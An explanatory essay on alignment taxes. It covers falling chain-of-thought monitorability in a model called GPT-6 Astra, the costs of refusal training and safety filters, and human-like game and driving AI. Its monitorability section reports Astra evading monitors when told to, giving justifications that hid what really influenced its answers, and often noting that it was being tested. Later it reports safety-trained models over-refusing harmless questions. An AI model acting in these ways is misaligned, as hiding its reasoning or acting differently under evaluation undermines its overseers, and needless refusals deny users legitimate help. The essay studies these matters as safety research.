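OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning compared with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reused the main tests from its earlier experiment, in which a second model acted as the monitor. This time the monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or all three.

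Astra scored worse than Sol when the monitor was given only the chain of thought, and generally when it was given everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often writes none. The gap narrowed, but didn't always close, when the two models' chains of thought were equally long. In one test, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't depend on the opinion. Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor was given only the models' actions, although OpenAI attributes some of this to flaws in the tests.

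The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, also tested Astra. It measured how long a competition mathematics problem has to take a human before the model, working without written reasoning, fails half the time. It also measured controllability, a model's ability to write its chain of thought as instructed, for example entirely in lower case. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

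| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problems solved without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the chain of thought followed (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The institute warns that the 30.9 minutes may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems or their answers in training. Taken at face value, the figure is 8.6 times Sol's, or about 3.1 doublings. Ward and colleagues estimated one doubling every 373 days, so this increase would normally take more than three years. Even if training on the problems had doubled the figure, the rest of the increase would equal about two years of progress. The comparison is rough because Ward and colleagues used many kinds of questions, but OpenAI also saw a large increase in what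 Astra can do without reasoning in text.

When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, far more often than Sol did. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a secret side task was hard enough to require written reasoning, a monitor with access to everything always detected it. Monitoring has therefore become weaker mainly on tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, and the range of those tasks has grown.

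OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged Astra to be better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models as becoming both safer and harder to monitor. However, the evidence that they are safer depends partly on monitoring. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo therefore gives little weight to Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests. Apollo could tell that Astra was thinking about being tested only because Astra wrote the thought down.

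### Architecture, better prediction or reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one, both likely contributors to the decline. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes increase what a model can do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

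Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The link with unwritten reasoning makes sense because people often write down a result without the working. A model predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" does best if it can multiply the numbers within a single pass. As its predictions improve, it learns more such shortcuts.

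draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without writing, and adds that architectural improvements such as loops can increase this ability further. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026, as Cotra and colleagues reported, so a sudden jump in Astra's unwritten reasoning would be unsurprising even without loops.

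The loops may still have contributed a lot. Ward and colleagues estimated from experiments with open models that each doubling in the length of task a model can do without writing comes with about 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, 3.1 doublings would require about 2.3 times as many layers. If Sol is about as deep as GPT-4, Astra's extra depth could account for most of the jump. But Ward and colleagues have little confidence in the estimate, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

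OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. Architecture could still affect unwritten reasoning, and the November report acknowledges that some architectural changes do. Isolating architecture's effect would require comparing two models with the same perplexity, one with loops and one without.

Reinforcement learning is the more likely cause of the rise in controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models could barely control their chains of thought, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. Astra, however, got better at it during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the content of Astra's reasoning to any significant extent. But Pachocki says that newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and that developers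 have to supervise many of these messages. A model that learns to control its messages might also learn to control its reasoning.

Controllability and unwritten reasoning also rose together, perhaps because a model that doesn't need its text to solve a problem can write whatever its instructions require.

### What it would cost to stop the decline

If the loops caused most of the decline, a developer could restore readability by leaving them out. The penalty would be a fixed k, perhaps well below Kahn's range of 2 to 10, so the developer would stay a constant distance behind its rivals.

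If better prediction caused the decline in readability, refusing one architecture would only slow it. A developer that wanted to keep its models as readable as they were in early 2026 would have to stop improving its base models, and would then fall another year behind its rivals each year. No fixed k can describe that penalty, which grows for as long as rivals keep improving.

The developer could offset part of this by letting a weaker base model reason for longer, which would take more inference compute. As with the small models in OpenAI's earlier experiment, longer reasoning helps only on tasks the weaker model can do at all.

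Training could also restore some of the lost readability at less expense. Anwar and colleagues' method improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons: one had learned to write less, another had learned to get past a monitor, and the third had trained on artificial documents. Since much of Astra's decline came from short, uninformative reasoning, the same approach might help Astra, though it would make the reasoning somewhat longer.

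But this training teaches a model to be informative when it writes, and the model can still act without writing. The habit may be enough for a model that has no reason to hide anything. Against a model that is trying to hide something, developers have relied on its need to write, and they can't restore that need without making the model less capable or its design shallower.

### What developers have promised

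OpenAI promised in Astra's system card not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for the limit. The promise also covers monitoring in general, so OpenAI could keep it by reading a model's internal numbers instead of its text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, is sceptical about such substitutes, arguing that OpenAI has no promising backup plan yet and that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop being able to do its present job within a year. OpenAI also said it had no current plans to offer a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. In the November report, OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to show that a model is safe enough.

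Pachocki went further in his essay, saying that OpenAI would hold back scaling on its own if necessary. He doesn't think any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published perplexity figures for their models, and draganover reports that both companies are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its models, as OpenAI has done. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The recommendation didn't bind their employers, although the European Union's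 code of practice has since turned part of it into a report that developers file with regulators.

### How much of this was competition?

OpenAI adopted a more efficient design that left less of the reasoning in text, and then limited how far it went. OpenAI says the limit was deliberate. But if further loops would have brought little benefit, OpenAI gave up little by limiting them, and we can't tell from this case what it would do when the benefit was large.

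The decline in readability through better prediction fits the argument from competition more closely. Every leading developer tries to lower its pretraining loss, because that makes models better at almost everything. If it also makes them harder to monitor, readability can disappear without any developer deciding to give it up.

Customers did little to prevent this, and they had little power to. OpenAI shows them summaries instead of the raw chain of thought, and the UK institute found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Customers can't pay extra for readable reasoning that they never see. Most of the demand for it comes from OpenAI itself, which now monitors all tasks in which Astra uses tools, inside and outside the company, at what it calls a significant compute cost.

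Developers could still have a strong incentive of their own to keep reasoning readable. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck on AI progress in general. If he is right, a company that can read its models' reasoning could train and release stronger ones sooner. But this would give it no advantage over a rival willing to go ahead without confidence in its monitoring.

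## What safety training and safeguards cost

Readable reasoning is one of several safety measures that can raise a developer's expenses or reduce a model's performance. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that check conversations for harmful content. Companies already use refusal training and filters in products, so there is better evidence about how these measures affect expenses and performance and whether competition eliminates them, although they don't make a model's design human-compatible.

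An alignment tax is the extra cost of making AI safe. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and says that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. In his talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) distinguished two responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing designs that are easier to align or finding better ways to align existing ones.

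### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), written while he worked at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is any ability the model loses through alignment. A development tax is what the developer spends on researchers, compute and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model enough to release it.

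Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra inference compute needed to make up for the loss. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned version, the tax is 100% and k is 2. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike counts a tax of 40%. But the unaligned model also writes one answer for each of those tasks, so the extra compute is 30% and k is 1.3.

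Leike guesses that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of this cost doesn't depend on model size, so its share shrinks as pretraining becomes more expensive.

The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later reduced it to about three months by reusing data and code. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a nine-month delay is equivalent to a k of 3.8, and a three-month delay to a k of 1.6. Leike warns that delays could grow again once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, because developers would need new alignment methods.

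In a competitive market, Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers who reach a model through an API, a connection between their software and the developer's, can easily switch to another company. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both rivals became more widely used. Leike acknowledges that the products differed in other ways. (Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download.)

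A developer may be able to afford a much larger tax when the AI does alignment research instead of competing for customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax raises the cost to only 11% of that budget.

### Early measurements

Early studies suggested that safety measures might not reduce the performance of large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models on Python problems with and without a prompt that encouraged them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. The study tested prompting here, which doesn't change a model's weights.

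*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found a similar pattern after actual training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. After this training, small models scored lower on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on language tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it contained some.

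OpenAI's large model InstructGPT did get worse at some question-answering and translation benchmarks, but, according to Leike, mixing pretraining data into the later training mostly reversed the losses. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that such losses grew as training raised the preference score. The most efficient remedy, which takes almost no compute, was to average the weights from before and after RLHF, so that a weight that had gone from 0.2 to 0.6 might become 0.4.

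### The tax on reasoning models

Models that reason at length seemed to lose far more capability from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason and trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusals in one set, DirectRefusal, came with a short, fixed line of reasoning, while those in the other, SafeChain, came with long chains of thought from another model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, then tried a remedy.

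| Model and training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| 32B, SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| 7B, before safety training | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| 7B, DirectRefusal reworded by the model | 48.7 | 1.9 |

The two models were tested on different sets of reasoning tests, so only scores for the same model are comparable. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.8 before reasoning training, so safety training with DirectRefusal erased all the gains from that training. The performance tax was therefore severe, but the development tax was negligible because the safety training took only ten minutes on eight chips.

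Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off might be unavoidable in models that learn to reason first and to refuse afterwards. Xie and colleagues suspected the data instead. The refusals came from other models or from people, so training on them also pulls the model towards an unfamiliar way of writing. Their remedy has three steps:

1. The model rewrites each example's reasoning and answer in its own words.
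2. A filter rejects rewrites that ramble or comment on the task, and restores the original text in their place.
3. The developer trains the model on the result.

This recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning score and kept nearly all of the safety gain. It helped less with STAR-1, a set of refusals with more careful reasoning, where the score rose only from 40.7 to 44.1.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman had already found a cheaper remedy that works with the original DirectRefusal data (*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, 2025). Ordinary training can change every weight independently. Their method instead adds a correction to each table of weights, calculated by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, training then sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Learning to refuse seems to require only a simple change like this,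 while unrestricted training also disturbs weights that the model needs for reasoning.

In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the restricted training made answers about as safe as full training did and kept reasoning close to its original level. It was much less effective on ordinary instruction-following models.

The newest of these methods, described in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), computes two updates at every training step, one to improve safety and one to improve reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For example, if reasoning would benefit from raising one weight by 1, while safety would benefit from lowering that weight by 1 and raising another by 2, the method drops the safety update's change to the first weight and keeps its change to the second. With this training, a 14-billion-parameter model's score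 on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.35 to 73.84, and its average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3.

Developers can also start safety training earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave one of them extra documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of its training text. In multiple-choice scenarios, that model picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model without the documents. After both models went through the same later training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%.

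Training on the documents lowered average performance on seven benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points, and writing them and training on them took compute. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. However, picking the right option in a written scenario is weak evidence of how a model would act when working by itself.

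Large performance losses therefore seem to come from crude methods, and researchers greatly reduced them within two years. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. These studies report lost points, not the compute needed to regain them, so they don't give a value for k. They also used open models, most far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

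### What reasoning tests miss

A model can keep its reasoning scores and still become less useful by refusing reasonable requests. Sun and colleagues tested this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Their 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one point on tests of general ability, but its refusal rate on these questions rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. Further training on harmless examples lowered the rate to 22.33%, still almost five times the original. In ordinary use the rate would be much lower, because few questions are so easy to misread.

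Safety training can also make a model's answers less useful when it doesn't refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with versions whose weights had been edited to remove their tendency to refuse. They asked the models 1,800 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in six languages, and another AI model judged which answers were more helpful. On the hardest of the three question sets, refusals explained most of the safety-trained models' disadvantage. On the other two, both versions refused about equally often, but the safety-trained models still lost many comparisons, mainly because their answers were less practical or covered less.

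The disadvantage was usually larger in other languages than in English, even in Chinese, where the safety gain was nearly the same. A company that sells mainly in Korea or Thailand may therefore face a larger disadvantage than it would measure on English benchmarks, and a local competitor could exploit that.

### Filters that became cheaper

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and run a separate filter, or classifier, beside it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material such as help with chemical weapons. The filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, a k of about 1.24. They raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

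Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) reports that the successor would need about 1% extra compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, and gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests. For a service that spends 60% of its budget on compute, the first version would have added about 14% to total costs in 2025, and the second 0.6% a year later. By Leike's 10% standard, the first version might have driven customers away, while the second would hardly affect the price.

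The saving came from reusing computation that the model already does. The first check is now a probe, which multiplies the model's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter filter would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the results of both checks determine whether that traffic is blocked.

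The improvement wasn't steady from one design to the next. The table shows the compute for each design, with the previous generation's filters set to 100.

| Design | Relative compute for filtering | Requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036 |
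| Probe first, larger filter if needed | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Anthropic first accepted a 50% increase in cost to get better protection, then found ways to reduce that cost. In this comparison, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. The drop between the headline figures of 0.38% and 0.05% is much larger, but those figures came from different measurements.

This is a counterexample to the premise that the cost of a constraint persists. But the filters cover a narrow range of subjects, and a company screening for many more would probably have to escalate more conversations.

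### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work may earn more than it costs. Supporters of this idea speak of "alignment windfalls", and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can add capability. For example, a company that sells research tools may find that checking every claim makes its product both safer and more valuable.

Instruction-following is the clearest case. A model that has only learned to predict text is hard to use because it may continue a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's own service, people preferred InstructGPT's answers even when it had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion and was given worked examples. The smaller model needs about 1/135 of the compute for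 an answer of the same length, so k was below 0.01 for this kind of work. The paper concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

Once buyers wanted this training, competition led more developers to adopt it. It stopped being an advantage, because the best rival system now follows instructions too. When we calculate k for a new safety measure, the baseline already includes the benefits of this training.

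However, those gains came from making the model helpful, which is different from making it refuse harmful requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* found a tension between the two goals, although larger preference models handled both better. Leike also points out that the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out content restrictions, which may themselves reduce performance. Customers benefit directly from a model that follows their instructions, but gain little when it refuses to help someone else make a weapon.

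A safeguard that customers don't value can still pay for itself if it lets a company sell a product it would otherwise have to hold back. Anthropic's policy requires adequate safeguards before it releases models that could substantially help people make such weapons. Without the filters, Anthropic would have had to delay or cancel a release. This incentive depends on Anthropic keeping its policy, and a rival without such a policy doesn't have the same incentive.

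### What computer security shows

The computing industry has accepted similar overhead from security fixes. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that could let a program read data belonging to other programs. The flaws came from shortcuts that processors use to save time, so the fixes made computers slower. Microsoft expected slowdowns of less than 10% on recent PCs and noticeable ones on some older machines. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, measured performance losses of 8–19% for some database work and 2–5% for scientific computing. A 19% loss means a company needs about 1.23 times as many machines for the same work, which is almost the same overhead as Anthropic's first filters added.

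Several things made the slowdown acceptable. The companies that ran the machines were protecting their own data and their customers', and a cloud provider that left the flaws unfixed would have had trouble keeping business clients. Suppliers installed the fixes by default, so buyers had to make an effort to avoid them. The flaws affected chips from all the main manufacturers, so most competitors slowed down at about the same time, though not equally.

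Users would tolerate only so much slowdown. In late 2018, Linux developers turned on a further protection against Spectre by default, which halved the speed of some programs. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, objected, and the developers restricted the protection to programs that needed it most.

Memory-bounds checks are a security measure whose effect on software speed has become very small. They stop a program from reading or overwriting unrelated data when, for example, it tries to access the eleventh item in a list of ten. Programmers often left them out to make software faster. In 2024, Google reported that adding them to the standard C++ library used by its server software had slowed its services by an average of 0.30%. The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs and reduced one common type of crash by about 30%, so they probably saved enough engineering time to offset part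 of the added computing expense.

The new Anthropic filters add about 1% in overhead, which is closer to Google's checks than to the Spectre repairs. But Google's checks protect its own services, whereas many of the people protected by a filter against weapons requests will never buy anything from the AI company. Unless a rule makes competitors bear the same cost, the survival of such a filter depends more on its low cost and on the developer's willingness to keep it.

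## What it costs to make a machine think or act like a person

A developer who wants a human-like machine may want one that learned from human examples, behaves as people do, or reasons in steps a person could take. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

A spreadsheet that calculates mortgage payments follows steps a person could take, but it didn't learn from people and doesn't make the mistakes a tired clerk would. The chess engine Leela learned only by playing against itself, yet chess players found its style more human than they expected, according to the research project Maia Chess. The project's own program, Maia, learned from human games and makes human mistakes, but it picks each move in a single pass through its network, without working through possible moves and replies.

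| System | Learned from human examples | Behaves as people do | Reasons in steps a person could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage spreadsheet | No | No | Yes |
| Leela | No | Partly | No |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go program, 2016) | Yes | No | No |
| Maia | Yes | Yes | No |

Games are a good place to measure what each property costs, because programs can play each other thousands of times. The results give each program an Elo rating, and a player who is d points ahead has an expected score per game of

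1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo Lee, which beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. Google DeepMind (2017) built AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the rules and started with random moves. It beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. With a gap that large, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,000.

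According to Scientific American, AlphaGo Lee played on 48 specialised chips and AlphaGo Zero on four. Training took many more. AlphaGo Lee lost every game to AlphaGo Zero despite having twelve times as many chips, so its k for playing was above 12.

Human games account for only part of that penalty, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, is a fairer comparison. It had nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-made descriptions of the board. Its rating on Google DeepMind's chart is about 4,750, so AlphaGo Zero should beat it about nine times in ten.

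Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design purely to imitate experts, using a large collection of their games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of self-play. Self-play was more effective partly because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as much experience as its owner will pay for.

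### Chess programs that copy people's mistakes

The chess engine Maia gives up playing strength on purpose. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero's design but trained it to predict the move a person made instead of the best move (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). They left out the search through possible continuations because it made the predictions worse. On Lichess, the chess site that supplied the training games, Maia matched up to 53% of human moves, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish, the strongest engine (Lichess, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*). The newest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*).

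Maia Chess says its models can imitate players rated 600 to 2600 on Lichess. Stockfish 17.1, which is no longer the newest version, was rated 3,792 on the May 2026 blitz list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines. A gap of almost 1,200 points would mean that Maia scores about one point per thousand games against Stockfish. That figure is uncertain because Lichess rates people against each other and CCRL rates programs against each other, but Stockfish would still win nearly every game.

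Extra compute can't close this gap. When Maia imitates a player rated 1500, it has to make that player's mistakes, so a stronger move counts as an error. For winning games, k therefore has no finite value. Ordinary engines are worse than Maia at predicting people's moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that no version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% of human moves at any skill level they tested, while Maia's lowest result was 46%.

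Some customers want chess programs that make human mistakes. In *Bots 4.0*, Pettersson (2026) announced that Chessiverse had rebuilt its practice opponents on Maia-2 to make them play fewer "weird inhuman moves". A beginner learns little from losing to Stockfish every time, so Stockfish's extra strength has no value in this market unless Chessiverse can hide it.

A partly human style needn't make a chess engine much weaker either. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Leela, which has such a style, at 4,080 points and Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, although the two run on different hardware.

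Monroe and colleagues argue that human compatibility and performance need not conflict. Their network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to the ways pieces move. The same design produced Maia-3 and made Leela more than 100 points stronger. But these are separate models, with Maia-3 trained on human games and Leela on its games against itself. A developer can therefore use one efficient design for both purposes, but the result doesn't show that one model can imitate an average player and beat Stockfish at the same time.

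Imitating the best players may take more compute, because they calculate further ahead. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Maia-3 propose 16 plausible moves, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the evaluations. This raised the share of correctly predicted blitz moves from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000, but hardly improved predictions for players rated between 2500 and 2800. Search had made predictions worse in 2020, when the program used it to choose its own move, but it helps a model that has learned when strong players' judgments match Stockfish's evaluations.

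### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Human-likeness is worth more when a program has to work with people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players reveal their moves at the same time and need allies to do well, so each has to predict what the others will do. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself may settle on conventions that people don't share. But programs that only imitate people often play worse than the people they copy, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

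A method called piKL combines the two approaches. The program looks for the policy π, a probability for each possible move, that maximizes

expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is the anchor policy, a model of how likely people are to make each move. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π × ln(π ÷ τ) over all moves. It is zero when the program plays exactly as people do, and grows as the program favours moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If the value Q of each move is fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

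τ × exp(Q ÷ λ)

Suppose 80% of people would support a neighbour, which is worth 0.5, and 20% would attack, which is worth 1. With λ = 1, the program attacks 29% of the time, not much more often than people do. With λ = 0.1, it attacks 97% of the time. If people never made a certain move, its τ would be zero, and the program would never make it, however good it was.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested piKL in Diplomacy without messages between players. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored much higher. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. A little human-likeness therefore made the program stronger, probably because it predicted the other players better. However, its opponents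 in these games were copies of the imitation model, which favours a program that predicts human-like play.

Stronger evidence comes from games against people. Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, combined piKL with a language model that negotiated in ordinary English. In 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a newer program that applies the same kind of rule to a fine-tuned language model.

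### Thirty minutes of human driving

Drivers also depend on shared conventions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars by self-play with a penalty for departing from recorded human driving (*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*). The cars reached their destinations 93% of the time, collided 3% of the time and left the road 3.5% of the time.

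That experiment covered only 200 traffic scenarios because the simulator was slow. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a faster simulator to give each driving program 20 billion steps of practice, or about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward did not discourage driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so any human-like driving habits had to come from the anchor.

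The table shows how each program did in 10,000 new scenarios in which the other road users followed recorded human paths. SMART is a leading imitation program.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions, % | Left the road, % | Trips completed safely, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
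| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, though the cars left the road more often. The remaining collisions were also milder, with about 2% occurring above 15 miles an hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

Both self-play programs practised for 20 billion steps, so k for training was close to 1, apart from the compute needed to consult the anchor. The anchored cars took longer, averaging 64 steps per trip (6.4 seconds) instead of 38 (3.8 seconds). But a taxi company couldn't use most of the time the faster cars saved, because they saved it by squeezing through narrow gaps and cutting in front of others.

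The results may not carry over to real roads, because recorded drivers can't react to a car by making room for it or getting annoyed. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although they still did better than the other programs.

### Cognitive emulation

Maia and the anchored cars behave like people without reasoning like them. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture proposed restricting how an AI reasons by copying human reasoning, without simulating a brain. It wanted to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning systems whose limits people would know in advance.

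Conjecture argued that people have long experience of managing minds like their own. We know roughly what an accountant can do in an afternoon, which mistakes are likely and how a second accountant can catch them. If an AI solved problems only in steps that a person could take, much of this knowledge would apply to it. Conjecture therefore wanted to minimize what it called "magic", computation that produces a useful result in a way nobody can explain.

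One objection to confining a system to human-sized steps is that it couldn't compete. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without any human examples. A confined system would also have to work through questions that GPT-5.5 can answer at once, so its inference costs could be many times higher. One LessWrong commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* complained that the plan would have an impact only if Conjecture was "extraordinarily successful", because other researchers couldn't add its parts to their own systems.

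Conjecture answered that it wasn't trying to build the most powerful system. It thought boundable systems were far easier to achieve than full alignment and a useful step towards it. On this view, they need to be capable enough to help with the remaining research, not to win customers from unrestricted models. That lowers the required capability but doesn't change k, so the plan still needs rivals to hold back or someone to fund it at a loss. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, which would have slowed the competition.

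The proposal has since become more like ordinary software engineering. In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software". By August 2026, *Cognitive Emulation* was the title of a Conjecture product page that described automating companies' routine work with separate components and using language models "sparingly", each trained for a specific task. This version could be cheaper to run than a general model, because a fixed program needs far less compute to copy a figure from an invoice into an account. But it competes on predictable office work, where people can specify the steps beforehand, so it doesn't test whether human-style reasoning can keep up on problems that nobody knows how to break down.

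### Is human data a ceiling or a subsidy?

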